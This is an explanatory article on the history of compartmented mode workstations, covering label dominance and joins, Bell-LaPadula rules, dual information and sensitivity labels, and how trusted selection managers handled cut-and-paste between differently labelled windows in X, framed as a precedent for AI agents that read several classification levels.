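# Cut-and-paste between security labels on compartmented mode workstations, and what it predicts for AI agents that read several levels at once

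## Classification labels and the workstation that showed several at once

A compartmented mode workstation (CMW) was a desktop computer that could show material at different security classifications in separate windows on one screen, and that controlled what the user could copy between them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) asked for such machines in the 1980s. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, worked out the security requirements and built a prototype, and several computer makers later sold commercial versions. The central difficulty arose when a user who was allowed to read both a very secret document and a less secret one wanted to move text between them. An AI agent that reads documents at several classifications and then writes something raises a similar difficulty.

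### Labels, dominance and the join

The United States sorts classified information into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do. To read a document, a person needs a clearance at least as high as the document's level. Much intelligence also belongs to one or more compartments, named categories that each require a separate authorisation, often because the material would reveal a particular source or method. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005), a retrospective on multilevel security, explains that even people with the right clearance may look only at what their work requires, a condition called need-to-know.

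A label puts the level and the compartments together. In a set of lecture slides, Bellovin (2005), in *Access Control Matrix*, writes it as a pair (L, C), where L is the level and C is the set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) exactly when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

The levels, from lowest to highest, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Bellovin imagines two employees: Pat, cleared for (Secret, {Subs}), and Chris, cleared for (Top Secret, {Planes}). Pat can read a torpedo file labelled (Secret, {Subs}), because every label dominates itself. Pat cannot read a sonar file at (Top Secret, {Subs}), because the compartment matches but Secret is below Top Secret. Chris can read a runway file at (Confidential, {Planes}), but Pat cannot, despite having a higher level than the file,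 because Pat lacks the Planes compartment. Chris has a higher level than Pat but lacks Subs, so neither label dominates the other and neither employee has the higher clearance.

Now suppose that somebody writes a report from the torpedo file and the runway file. Its label should be the join of theirs, the lowest label that dominates both. To find it, take the higher level and pool the compartments:

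(Secret, {Subs}) joined with (Confidential, {Planes}) = (Secret, {Subs, Planes}).

A label of (Top Secret, {Troops, Subs, Planes}) would also dominate both files, but it would add restrictions that neither source requires. Even the join is awkward, because neither Pat nor Chris can read the report, although Pat could read one source and Chris the other.

The US Department of Defense (1985) included the same rule in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. A printout's label had to show the highest level of anything in it and all the compartments of its contents, but no others. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a join, so the rule always produces a label. But the number of possible labels grows fast as compartments are added. Two levels allow eight labels with two compartments and 2,048 with ten.

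### Why a cleared person may not write down

Most systems that enforce labels follow the Bell-LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at MITRE in the 1970s. The model lets a program read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label ("no reading up"), and write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's ("no writing down").

The first rule restates the clearance system for computers. The second, which stops someone with a Top Secret clearance from saving a file at Secret, guards against Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly doing something their users would never have chosen. The person has already promised not to give secrets away and faces prosecution for doing so, but neither restrains a program that acts without the person's knowledge.

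Cryptosmith describes an attacker, cleared only for Confidential, who hides a macro (a small program embedded in a document) in a Confidential file and asks a colleague with a Top Secret clearance to open it. The macro runs with the colleague's permissions and tries to copy Top Secret files into a directory that the attacker can read. Ordinary file permissions would allow this, but the two rules prevent it whether the word processor is running at Top Secret or Confidential. At Top Secret, the macro can read the files but cannot write to the attacker's Confidential directory, while at Confidential it can write to the directory but cannot read the files.

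The defence works because it refuses the copy no matter who requested it. The operating system cannot distinguish a request from the macro from one made by the person at the keyboard, so it refuses both. The user cannot switch the rules off either, because a Trojan horse running with the user's permissions could then do the same. The rules also block legitimate work. An analyst running a word processor at Top Secret cannot save a paragraph into a Secret file, even if the paragraph obviously contains no secrets.

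Many systems were stricter in practice. The second rule, taken literally, lets a Confidential program overwrite a Top Secret file that it cannot read. Bellovin notes that the usual rule therefore allows writing only when the program and the file have the same label.

### One report, several machines

Before a single computer could be trusted to enforce labels, the simplest way to keep classification levels apart was to use separate computers. Few organisations could afford a machine for every level, according to Cryptosmith, though some sites bought computers solely for highly classified work. Others ran one machine at different levels in turn, and their security officers worried about what the previous session had left in memory or on the disk. These arrangements were hardest on an analyst whose report drew on several sources. Even with a separate machine for each level, the analyst could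 read everything but couldn't copy a sentence from one screen to the next.

The other common answer was to run the whole system at the label of the most sensitive data on it, an arrangement called system high. This kept all the material in one place, but every user needed clearance for all of it. *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (Neugent and Olson, 1985), a guidance document for the Department of Defense, specifies that everything leaving such a system must bear the system's highest classification and all its restrictions until an authorised person has reviewed it by hand. A Confidential paragraph printed from a Top Secret system was therefore marked Top Secret.

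Neugent and Olson compare these arrangements with two more demanding ones and give each a minimum grade on the Orange Book's scale, which rises from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. The grades below are for systems that hold classified data, in settings without strong protection against malicious software.

| Mode | Who is cleared for what | What the computer must keep apart | Minimum grade |
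|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Every user is cleared for everything and needs to know all of it | Nothing | None |
| System high | Every user is cleared for everything, but not all need to know all of it | Users without need-to-know | C2 |
| Compartmented | Access requires Top Secret, but some users lack some compartments | Compartments | B1, or B2 with more than two compartments |
| Multilevel | Some users are not cleared for the highest level present | Levels and compartments | B1 to A1, depending on the gap |

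The grade depends on the gap between the least-cleared user and the most sensitive data. Neugent and Olson score both and subtract the user's score from the data's. A user with a Top Secret clearance and a special background investigation scores 5. Top Secret data scores 6 in a single compartment and 7 in several, so the gap in compartmented mode is typically 1 or 2. They judged that if uncleared users shared the system, the gap would be too wide for any computer of the time to protect the data without additional safeguards. Compartmented mode was a fairly modest goal because every user had already passed a demanding investigation, and the machine only had to stop them from seeing compartments they weren't authorized to see.

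The intelligence agencies were cautious about compartmented mode. An undated draft directive, CIA's *Security of Foreign Intelligence in Automated Systems and Networks*, lets an agency head delegate approval of a system-high installation but requires the head to approve compartmented mode personally. It also requires anyone with unescorted access to a terminal to hold a Top Secret clearance and formal approval for all the data meant for that terminal. The software must check labels on every file and device, keep an audit trail, and clear whatever one user's program left in memory before another program can use the space.

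### What the DIA asked for

By the mid-1980s, ordinary commercial workstations had become good enough that the DIA wanted them for its analysts. *Compartmented Model Workstation* (Cummings, Fullan and colleagues, 1987) describes the project that followed. MITRE wrote *Security Requirements for System High and Compartmented Mode Workstations*, and a development team tried to implement each requirement as it took shape. The team found a workable approach to every requirement and showed that commercial programs could run as shipped on the modified operating system. This mattered because the workstations would have been much less useful to analysts without their usual software.

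This is the builders' report on a prototype, so it is good evidence that the requirements were feasible but much weaker evidence about daily use. The same is true of a later paper, *Compartmented mode workstation* (1990), in which Berger, Picciotto and colleagues say their window system let users work easily at several levels and gave them security information without getting much in the way.

The DIA turned the work into standards in 1991. A specification for encoding labels came out in June and the first version of the *Compartmented Mode Workstation Evaluation Criteria* in November, according to a reference list republished by Oracle. Woodward, of MITRE, prepared the encoding specification under the DIA's direction. According to its introduction, reprinted in Oracle's *Compartmented Mode Workstation Labeling* (2014), a standard was needed because the intelligence agencies needed many of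 these machines, and each had to interpret the others' labels. The criteria set the minimum that a workstation had to meet for approval in compartmented mode under a DIA policy manual from June 1980.

The trade press called the compartmented mode workstation (CMW) "B1-plus", according to Nextgov's 1996 article *Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications*. A plain B1 system already attached labels to programs and files, enforced the two Bell-LaPadula rules and kept an audit trail. The CMW requirements added several things, most of which followed from showing one user more than one label at once.

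The most visible addition was the labelled window. *Secure Multi-Level Windowing in a B1 Certifiable Secure UNIX (R) Operating System* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, says that designers of earlier multilevel systems had planned only for "dumb" terminals, because they assumed that any terminal able to run its own programs was bound to be insecure. B1 systems did get windows, but a Hewlett-Packard manager told Nextgov that without the CMW additions, every window on the screen had to be at the same level. On a CMW each window had its own label, and a trusted window manager, the part of the system that draws and arranges windows, kept track of them. Users would want to copy between windows with different labels, so the system also needed a rule for pasting.

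Labels on a screen are only useful if the user can believe them. Any program that can draw in a window can draw a false label or a convincing fake password prompt. The requirements therefore called for a trusted path, a channel between the user and the security software that ordinary programs can neither imitate nor intercept. The Orange Book required no trusted path at B1. It required one for logging in from B2 upward, and for other security-critical events, such as a change of level, only from B3.

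The other large addition was an information label, which recorded how sensitive the contents actually were. A CMW kept it alongside the sensitivity label, which alone decided access. Berger and colleagues say the information label was meant to prevent overclassification, as when a system-high printer stamped Top Secret on a Confidential paragraph. Nextgov also lists trusted networking among the additions, along with least privilege, the principle that each program should have only the powers its task requires.

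An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using other programs, called tools, to search files, run code or send messages. Its context window is all the text it can use when producing its next output, including its instructions, the documents it has read and the results from its tools. When those documents come from several levels, how far does experience with the CMW predict what will happen to the labels and to the people who have to work with them?

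## Two labels on everything: what may be seen and what is actually there

An analyst logs in to a CMW at Top Secret, opens an editor and writes a colleague a note about lunch. The system labels the new file Top Secret because it was created in a Top Secret session, in case a Trojan horse has copied secrets into it. The label stays on the file unless somebody with a special privilege lowers it. On a machine with one label per file, a colleague cleared only for Secret cannot read the note, and a printed copy comes out stamped Top Secret.

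To fix this, MITRE left that label, the sensitivity label, unchanged and added an information label, which records that the note contains nothing classified.

### What each label describes

Oracle's reprint of the DIA's encoding specification defines both labels in its glossary. Every access decision depends on the sensitivity label, so that label has to cover both the container (a file, a window or a running program) and the data in it. As a result, it sometimes overstates how sensitive the data are.

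An information label describes only the data. Besides a level and compartments, it has markings, which are words that must appear on a document but that the computer does not use to control access. Examples are NOFORN (not for foreign nationals), PROPIN (contains proprietary information) and REL, which is followed by the countries to which the document may be released. Many intelligence codewords are also markings.

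Each sensitivity label must dominate the level and compartments of the information label beside it, and the user's clearance must dominate the sensitivity label. Markings don't count in either comparison.

The written form puts the information label first and the sensitivity label after it in square brackets, as in IL[SL]. A file labelled SECRET NOFORN [TS A B] holds Secret data barred to foreigners, but only someone cleared for Top Secret with compartments A and B can open it. The lunch note would be UNCLASSIFIED [TS]. The DIA's software spelled out the level in information labels and abbreviated it in sensitivity labels. An example program in Oracle's Trusted Solaris manuals prints a process's label as ADMIN_LOW [TS], where ADMIN_LOW is the lowest label on the system. Trusted Solaris 7 kept the written form but, according to Oracle, fixed every information label at ADMIN_LOW.

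### Woodward's case for a second label

Woodward published the dual-label design in a 1987 conference paper, *Exploiting the Dual Nature of Sensitivity Labels*. Three years later he restated the case for it in a position paper for a government workshop. The paper appears in *Security Labels for Open Systems*, Nazario's (1990) collection of the workshop contributions. Woodward lists four faults in using sensitivity labels alone.

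One problem, which also affects the lunch note, is that information can end up with a higher label than its contents warrant. In Woodward's example, a process running at Secret copies a Confidential file, and the copy becomes Secret although its contents are the same. Woodward wrote that this mattered to intelligence agencies because their data are useful only to the extent that the agencies can release them to outsiders.

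A session's sensitivity label is fixed, so an analyst has to guess the right label for the finished report before knowing which sources will matter. If the guess is too low, some sources won't open, and the analyst has to log in again at a higher label and upgrade the draft. If it is too high, the report is overclassified and somebody must downgrade it before anyone can use it. By then it may draw on so many documents that the right label is hard to work out.

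Turning a marking into a compartment makes exceptions hard to grant. Suppose a security officer makes NOFORN a compartment, attaches it to every NOFORN document and gives it to every US citizen. The originator of a document can normally let a particular foreigner read it, but the computer now has no way to allow this. Removing the compartment from the document would open it to all foreigners, and giving the compartment to the foreigner would open every other NOFORN document to that person. A separate compartment for each exception would work, but it could use up all the system's compartments and would be very cumbersome to administer.

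Release markings fit even less well, because a compartment narrows access and a release marking widens it. Woodward shows that they can still be expressed as compartments that mean "not releasable to country 1", "not releasable to country 2" and so on. With three countries, a document releasable only to country 1 gets the compartments for countries 2 and 3. Citizens of country 1 hold those same two compartments, so they can read it. Citizens of country 2 hold the compartments for countries 1 and 3, so they cannot read it because they lack the one for country 2. Woodward thought this scheme extremely complicated, and it still did not allow exceptions.

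The last fault appears when computers with different security grades exchange files. For example, a B1 machine that handles both Confidential and Secret data might send a Confidential file to an A1 machine. The A1 machine cannot rely on the weaker machine's label, so it must treat the file as Secret. If it stores only one label, it loses the record that the file was labelled Confidential. With two labels, it can set the sensitivity label to Secret and keep Confidential as the information label.

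These are a designer's arguments with invented examples, and the paper has no figures on how often analysts guessed wrong or how much material they overclassified. Graubart (1988) made a similar case in *Dual labels revisited*, also from MITRE, and added a practical benefit. Users could stay at one security level, work on data from lower levels, and still get the right label on the result.

### Why not let a single label float?

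A simpler design would have kept one label and let it rise as data came in. An empty file would start with the lowest label and take on the label of whatever a program wrote to it. The *Security Modeling Guide*, which the National Computer Security Center issued in 1992 for people writing formal models of secure systems, says that most such schemes create covert channels, which are ways of passing information through system features not meant to carry it.

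For example, a Trojan horse that has read Top Secret data could send them to a Confidential program one bit at a time, using a set of Confidential files that the two share. To send a 1, the Trojan horse writes to a file, which raises the file's label, and to send a 0 it leaves the file alone. The Confidential program then tries to open the file. If the system refuses, the bit was 1, and if the file opens, it was 0. With enough files, the Confidential program can reconstruct a whole document without reading anything the Trojan horse wrote.

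The channel works because access depends on a label that another program can change. In Woodward's design, access depends on the sensitivity label, which stays fixed. A second label can change, but it has no effect on access.

### Floating, step by step

The rules below follow Bodeau and Millen's model of the CMW, as the *Security Modeling Guide* summarises it, except for the rule for clearing, which comes from Woodward's position paper. P is a process, F is a file, and ⊔ is the join.

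- **Create.** A new process or file gets the sensitivity label of the user's session. Its information label starts at the lowest value on the system, because it contains no data yet.
- **Read.** P may read F only if SL(P) dominates SL(F). After the read, IL(P) becomes IL(P) ⊔ IL(F).
- **Write.** P may write to F only if SL(F) dominates SL(P). After the write, IL(F) becomes IL(F) ⊔ IL(P).
- **Clear.** When a program empties F, IL(F) returns to the lowest value and SL(F) stays as it was.

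The information label can never rise above the sensitivity label. Suppose P reads F. Before the read, SL(P) dominates IL(P), and SL(F) dominates IL(F). The access check requires SL(P) to dominate SL(F), so SL(P) also dominates IL(F). Since SL(P) dominates both information labels, it must dominate their join, which is the new IL(P). The proof for a write is the same with P and F exchanged.

With these rules, an analyst no longer has to guess which compartments a report draws on. Woodward describes an analyst who works at Top Secret with compartments A, B and C, the highest label the analyst's clearance permits, and so can open every source. The finished report has the sensitivity label TS A B C, but its information label omits C because the analyst used nothing from that compartment. The analyst can then ask for the sensitivity label to be lowered to TS A B. Woodward called the information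 label a "downgrading hypothesis". It suggests how far the sensitivity label could be lowered, but lowering it still requires a decision and a privilege.

He also proposed using the labels to catch viruses. If a program from a bulletin board gets a marking that nothing else on the system has, every file it secretly alters will pick up that marking, and a regular scan can look for it.

### Words that add up and words that cancel

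Taking the join of two levels and two sets of compartments is easy. Markings are harder, because some should accumulate when documents are merged and others should disappear. The DIA called this process of combining labels "adjudication." In the encodings format that Oracle republishes, an information label consists of a number from 0 to 255 for the level and two strings of up to 128 bits, one for compartments and one for markings. The system adjudicates two labels by keeping the larger number and combining the strings with a logical OR, so a bit in the result is 1 if it is 1 in either source. For example, compartment strings of 10100000 and 11010001 combine to make 11110001.

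For an ordinary word such as NOFORN, a bit of 1 means the word is present. If one source is NOFORN, the combination is NOFORN.

Release markings need the opposite rule. If one document is releasable to Canada and another is not, a report that draws on both should not go to Canada. As another contributor to the 1990 workshop put it, compartments are ORed and release markings are ANDed. The DIA's software only performed ORs, so the encodings defined release markings as inverse words, where 0 means the word is present and 1 means it is absent. An OR gives 0 only when both bits are 0, so the combined label keeps the word only if both sources have it. This is the same trick as "not releasable to", applied to a label that doesn't affect access.

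Oracle's *Information Label Adjudication* gives examples using placeholder words. Word2 and Word6 are both inverse words. Combining a file marked Word2 with a file marked Word6 gives a file marked with neither. Combining a file marked Word2 with one marked both Word2 and Word6 gives a file marked Word2.

Words can also form hierarchies. If one word has the bits 10 and another has 11, combining them gives 11, and only the higher word appears. Words with the bits 10 and 01 can combine into a third word that neither source had, which is useful when two facts together need their own marking. The encodings can also define a word that becomes a stricter one when its document is combined with any document that lacks it.

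### Three documents and a report

An analyst starts an editor in a session at Top Secret with compartments A and B, reads three documents and writes a report. The first document is CONFIDENTIAL REL CANADA/NORWAY [C], the second is SECRET A REL CANADA [S A], and the third is SECRET PROPIN [S]. The session's sensitivity label, TS A B, dominates the sensitivity labels of all three documents, so the analyst can open them.

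In the table, the compartment bits stand for A and B, and the release bits stand for Canada and Norway. The release bits are inverse, so 0 means releasable.

| Step | Editor's information label afterwards | Compartment bits | Release bits | PROPIN bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor starts | UNCLASSIFIED | 00 | 00 | 0 |
| Reads the first document | CONFIDENTIAL REL CANADA/NORWAY | 00 | 00 | 0 |
| Reads the second | SECRET A REL CANADA | 10 | 01 | 0 |
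| Reads the third | SECRET A PROPIN | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Writes the report | SECRET A PROPIN | 10 | 11 | 1 |

The new file starts with the lowest information label and then takes on the editor's information label, so the report is SECRET A PROPIN [TS A B]. Nothing in the information label justifies Top Secret or compartment B, so the sensitivity label can be lowered to S A if an authorized person agrees. Until then, a reader cleared only for Secret with compartment A cannot open the report, even though it seems to contain nothing above that level.

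The report could no longer be released to Norway after the second document, or to Canada after the third. The final label depends on when the analyst writes the report, but not on the order of the reads. If the analyst had saved the report to a new file after the second document and stopped there, it would have kept REL CANADA.

The release bits in the first row need explaining, because in a classified label with no release marking, every release bit is 1. If an empty label worked the same way, the editor would start with release bits of 11, and since an OR can never turn a 1 back into a 0, no report written on the system could ever be releasable to anyone. The encodings prevent this with initial markings, the marking bits that a label has by default at each level. The release bits must start at 0 at UNCLASSIFIED, and they start at 1 from CONFIDENTIAL upward. The bits of an unclassified file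 therefore make it releasable to every country on the list. Oracle explains that release markings have an "output minimum" of CONFIDENTIAL, which hides the words on an unclassified label but leaves the bits in place. The same values follow from the glossary's definition of the lowest information label, which every other information label must dominate. A starting label with release bits of 11 would not meet that definition, because the first document, whose release bits are 00, would not dominate it.

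A mistake at a higher level would be more dangerous. The software treats any initial marking bits that an administrator leaves out as 0. If the administrator forgot to set the release bits for SECRET, a document that a user labelled plain SECRET would be marked releasable to both countries. Reading the third document would then leave REL CANADA on the finished report, wrongly marking it as fit to send to Canada.

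Initial markings can also attach an ordinary word to everything at a level. A site that treats all its classified data as NOFORN can make NOFORN a default word above UNCLASSIFIED, so every classified information label automatically includes it. This kind of default never cancels, whatever the sources.

### Where the information label goes wrong

If a user opens a Secret file in an editor and then writes today's date to a new file, the date gets a Secret information label. This happens because the floating rules apply to whole processes, and the operating system cannot track which bytes in the editor's memory influenced the ones it writes out. The user can avoid this by typing the date in a freshly started editor. But if the same editor stays open all day, its label can only rise, and a lunch note written at five o'clock gets the join of the labels on everything the editor has read since morning.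 The information label therefore fixes the original problem only for programs that have not yet read anything sensitive.

Deleting sensitive text does not lower the label. If a user copies a Secret paragraph into a draft and removes it before saving, the file still gets a Secret label because the editor has already read the paragraph. If an earlier version of the file contained the paragraph, the file's label also stays at Secret because writing to a file can raise its label but not lower it. Only emptying the file resets its label, and the label then stays low only if the new text comes from a process with a low label. This caution has some basis, since a word processor may keep deleted text in the file so that changes can be undone.

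The label can be too low as well as too high. A user might read a Secret sentence in one window and type it by hand into another. Neither floating rule applies, because no program read the Secret file and then wrote to the new one. Under the usual arrangement, according to the *Security Modeling Guide*, users know how sensitive their own typing is and supply the label themselves. If this user forgets, the sentence ends up in a file with an UNCLASSIFIED information label. The sensitivity label still protects it if both windows are at Top Secret, but if the second window is at Confidential, the only protection is the user's promise not to give secrets away.

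Closing that gap would mean labelling people. The guide does this when it adapts the CMW model to a rule for stock market analysts, who may not advise a company once they have seen inside information from another in the same industry. Each analyst has an information label that starts empty and gains a company's name whenever the analyst reads that company's secrets. The system refuses any read that would put two competitors in the label, so here the floating label does control access. Labelling people this way on a CMW would catch the retyped sentence, but everything a person wrote after a morning of reading would then get the join of the labels on the morning's documents, even if it used nothing from them.

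Some facts are more sensitive together than apart, and the join doesn't account for this. In the guide's example, the names of manufacturing companies are unclassified, but the name of the company that makes a particular spy plane is classified. A user who works out the connection from unclassified files and writes it down produces a classified sentence with an unclassified information label. The encodings can handle such combinations only if somebody has foreseen them, by giving each half its own word and defining a third word for the pair.

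A hostile program can also make the label too low on purpose, because floating labels still create a covert channel in the two-label design. Suppose two processes run in the same Top Secret session, and the first has read a Secret file. The first process writes to some files and leaves others alone. The second checks which information labels have risen, without reading any contents, and decodes the Secret text from the pattern. It then writes the text to a new file, which gets an UNCLASSIFIED information label. According to the guide, such a channel can make information labels wrong but cannot get round the access rules. That is correct, since the new file still has a Top Secret sensitivity label. But Woodward wanted people to consult the information label when deciding whether to lower the sensitivity label, and a false UNCLASSIFIED would mislead them in that decision.

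### How accurate a floating label can be

The *Security Modeling Guide* says that controlling the flow of information and marking it accurately are separate goals that may conflict, in some situations unavoidably. It adds that, as of 1992, modellers had described strategies for keeping labels accurate but had not modelled accuracy itself. Clare Robinson and Simon Wiseman, of Britain's Defence Research Agency, took up this problem in *Using security models to investigate CMW design and implementation* (1994). They built several models of a computer with floating labels to make sense of the dual-label design and of the differences between the versions on sale.

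All their models are pessimistic, meaning that they count any information flow that could have happened as one that did. Some are more pessimistic than others, so each gives a different guarantee about how accurate a label is. The Bodeau–Millen rules instead count only the flows that an operation is meant to produce, which is why the pair of processes in the Top Secret session can defeat them.

The companion paper *A Consideration of the Modes of Operation for Secure Systems* (Robinson and Wiseman, 1994) assumes that every piece of information has a true class. Under that assumption, if a model is pessimistic enough to count every possible flow inside the machine, and every input arrives with the right label, a file's floating label always dominates the true class of anything copied into it, so the label is never too low. It can still be too high, because many of the flows the model counts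 never took place. A less pessimistic model gives labels closer to the true class but misses more of the real flows.

At the far end of that scale, the information label stops being useful. If any two programs in a session could have exchanged data, then under the model's assumption that they did, every file they write gets the join of the labels on everything any of them has read. According to the companion paper, a system that cannot keep accurate labels internally must label all its output at the highest class it holds. This is system high, which the information label was supposed to improve on.

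## How text moved between windows with different labels

The floating rules apply when a program reads or writes a file. On a CMW built around the X Window System, the usual software for drawing windows on Unix machines, copied text went from one program to another through the window system without being written to a file. The designers therefore needed a second set of checks inside the window system.

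### A copy in the X Window System

In X, a server controls the screen, keyboard and mouse, and programs send it requests to open windows and draw in them. X gives the programs no direct link to one another, but they can all reach objects that the server stores. One such object is a property, a named piece of data attached to a window.

The text a user has highlighted is called the selection, and the program displaying it owns the selection. Only one program can own the selection at a time. Suppose the user highlights a sentence in program A and pastes it into program B.

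1. A notifies the server that it owns the selection. The sentence itself stays in A.
2. When the user pastes, B requests the selection from the server. The request gives B's window, the name of a property on that window and the format B wants.
3. The server forwards the request to A.
4. A writes the sentence into the property on B's window and notifies B.
5. B reads the sentence and deletes the property.

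The X server has no rule about who may paste what. According to *Interclient Communications*, a chapter of an X programming manual, the designers wanted X to provide "mechanism, not policy". They left the rules for copying to a separate document, which became a standard in July 1989. Epstein (1992), in *A Bibliography of Windowing Systems and Security*, complained that for security X instead offered "policy without mechanism". David Rosenthal, who wrote the 1989 standard, also drafted LInX ("Less INsecure X"), an early design for the windows of Sun's CMW.

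In step 4, A writes to a window that belongs to B. *Securing The X Window System With SELinux* (Kilpatrick, Salamon and Vance, 2003), a study for the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how a program that is free to do this can draw false information in another program's window or insert commands into a terminal. Forbidding programs to alter each other's windows would prevent this, but it would also stop pasting. An exception for pastes is hard to make because programs use properties for many other things, including drag-and-drop and instructions to the window manager. B can also give its property any name, so the server cannot identify pastes by name.

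Step 2 has a different weakness. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) points out that an X server cannot detect whether the user did anything to authorise B's request. B can ask for the selection at any moment, and clipboard managers routinely do so for a legitimate purpose, to keep a history of what the user has copied. If an analyst highlights a Top Secret sentence just to keep their place, a Confidential program could fetch it.

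### A trusted program in the middle

The usual solution was to put a trusted program, the selection manager, between the two windows, such as a Confidential window where a user highlights a sentence and a Secret window where the user pastes it. The fullest description comes from Carson, Ranganathan and colleagues in *Integrity mechanism for data transfer in a windowing system*, a patent that IBM applied for in 1994 and received in 1996.

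1. The Secret program requests the selection as usual. The X server diverts the request to the selection manager and adds the labels of both sides.
2. The manager compares the labels. If they were equal, it would let the request through, by default without an audit record. Here the destination is higher, so a dialog box asks the user to confirm an upgrade. For a downgrade, the manager would first check that the user had the privilege to downgrade.
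3. The manager creates a "shadow" window and property with the Confidential program's own security attributes. It sends that program an ordinary request naming the shadow instead of the real destination.
4. The Confidential program writes the sentence into the shadow property and reports that it has finished.
5. The manager takes exclusive control of the sentence. The user can now read it, change its information label or cancel the paste.
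6. The manager notifies an audit program, which stores a copy of the sentence, and waits until the record is complete.
7. The manager moves the sentence to the Secret program's window and notifies that program.
8. The Secret program reads the sentence and deletes the property, and the manager deletes the shadow.

Each program exchanges the same messages as on an ordinary X system, so in principle neither needs changes. Only the manager writes to a window it doesn't own.

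The shadow is needed because the request carries information. When a Secret program requests a Confidential program's selection, a message passes from Secret to Confidential. A Trojan horse in the Secret program could copy a line from a secret file, use it as the name of the property and request a paste. The Confidential program would then receive the line as part of the request. With the shadow, it receives only a name that the manager assigned.

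A Trojan horse could also signal by repeatedly taking and giving up ownership of the selection while a program at a lower label watched. To stop this, the server tells a program that the selection has no owner whenever the real owner's label is higher than the program's.

Taking control of the sentence in step 5 prevents a program from showing the user something harmless and replacing it once the user has approved. Carson and colleagues say that a CMW from SecureWare, a company that wrote secure versions of Unix for several computer makers, had this flaw, and that programs on it could even receive data before the user approved. SecureWare competed with IBM, and the patent is the only evidence here for the flaw.

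IBM's default policy let any user upgrade a selection but only privileged users downgrade one, though any user could raise or lower the selection's information label. A user could therefore paste today's date from an editor that had read a Secret file and mark it UNCLASSIFIED, a label the floating rules alone could not have given it.

Reviewing the data in step 5 only helps if the user can see everything in it. IBM's viewer could display text, images and integers, but it showed any other type of data as hexadecimal digits, which few analysts could have judged. A program can also hide text in a properly displayed image, using colour differences too small for anyone to notice. Epstein's bibliography includes a 1992 paper by Charles Kurak and John McHugh, *A Cautionary Note on Image Downgrading*, on how hard it is to judge images by viewing them in multilevel window systems.

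### Trusting the person but not the program

All these checks apply to a user who is cleared to read both windows. In March 1991, contributors to the Usenet group comp.unix.internals argued about whether that made sense. One had heard of a system that stopped users from pasting text from "secure" windows into "non-secure" ones. Newall (1991), in *Unix security additions*, asked whether the system also banned typing in the non-secure windows, since a user could retype the secret text.

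John Haugh replied that typing was allowed only because notepads and desk blotters don't have labels. At some point, he wrote, you have to trust the people you have given access to. A ban on pasting therefore seemed to him "a completely arbitrary restriction", as long as the user had the authority to downgrade information. But he conceded that few people should have that authority, so the ban might have some merit.

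In *Unix security additions* (1991), Ranum, who worked at the computer maker DEC, said that a user who retypes a Top Secret document has broken the law in a way software cannot prevent. The system could still help the prosecution, because its logs would show that the user had both documents open. He also relayed a colleague's explanation that the aim was partly to limit how fast anyone could steal information. At 40 words a minute, a typist needs more than four hours to copy a 10,000-word document, while a program can copy it in a fraction of a second.

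Margolin (1991), in *Unix security additions*, warned that even trusted users may run software that can't always be trusted. Many window systems let a program imitate the user's actions. If the user can paste from Top Secret to Confidential, a Trojan horse can do the same, and the user may never find out.

This answers Newall's objection because the rule against pasting addresses a different threat. It protects an honest analyst who is running a malicious program. It does little to stop a disloyal analyst, who can retype a document, photograph the screen or memorise the text. Blocking pastes is not enough to protect the honest analyst, though, because on an unmodified X server a program can also fabricate keystrokes and send them to another program's window. A Trojan horse could type out the document this way at software speed, so the window system also has to block fabricated keystrokes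 between windows with different labels.

Margolin thought that a site might relax the ban if pasting used a trusted path that unverified software could not imitate. He disliked this option because much of the window system would then have to be trusted code. He also wanted an audit record of every downgrade, but he saw that an investigator who found a leaked sentence in the log might struggle to trace it, because the buffer that holds the copied text usually doesn't record which document it came from. IBM's design solves part of this problem by storing the text along with the identities of both windows, but it doesn't record the document's name.

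A trusted path can show that a request came from the user, but not that the user's judgement is sound. In *C2 secure systems and the superuser*, another Usenet discussion that month, one participant argued that he should be able to downgrade his own information whenever he was on the trusted path. Somebody replied that the system couldn't rule out that he was doing it to leak the data, and that the administrators could give him the privilege if they trusted him to downgrade. On this view, a downgrade needs both a trusted path to rule out the Trojan horse and an earlier decision by somebody else to trust this user.

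### How different designs handled a paste

Seefried, who used to work at SecureWare, recalls that the CMW the company wrote for Apple did not allow pasting between windows with different labels. SecureWare also wrote similar systems for DEC and others. Ranum believed that DEC's product did allow such pastes, and that it raised the receiving document's label if the source's label was higher. Seefried was writing from memory and Ranum was unsure, so their accounts only suggest that the rule varied between products, even those from one supplier.

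Two conference papers from 1991 dealt with the problem in X. Jeffrey Picciotto's *Towards trusted cut and paste in the X Window System* discussed the security problems of pasting on multilevel versions of X. Glenn Faden's *Reconciling CMW requirements with those of X11 applications* described the window architecture of Sun's CMW. According to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide*, the server in the version Sun sold as Trusted Solaris kept a separate set of properties and selections for each sensitivity label. Programs at Secret shared one selection, programs at Confidential shared another, and a selection manager handled transfers between them.

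Trusted X, a prototype from the contractor TRW, allowed pasting only from a lower label to a higher one. Epstein, McHugh and colleagues (1993) designed it to meet the architectural requirements of the Orange Book's class B3, well above what the DIA required of a CMW. Such a system needs a core of trusted code small enough for evaluators to check thoroughly. TRW reduced the core by running separate copies of the window system's tasks at different labels instead of trusting one copy with everything. Because the system didn't allow downward pastes, it also needed no procedure for reviewing and approving them, but users had to retype even a harmless sentence from a Top Secret window to use it at a lower label.

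The window system of EROS, a research operating system developed at Johns Hopkins University, guarded against hostile programs running at the same label as their victims. Shapiro and colleagues complained that CMW designers had paid almost no attention to this threat. IBM's default policy, for example, allowed a paste between two Secret windows without asking the user to confirm it, so a malicious Secret program could collect whatever the user highlighted in other Secret programs. EROS let programs communicate through the window system only when the system could trace the communication to an act by the user.

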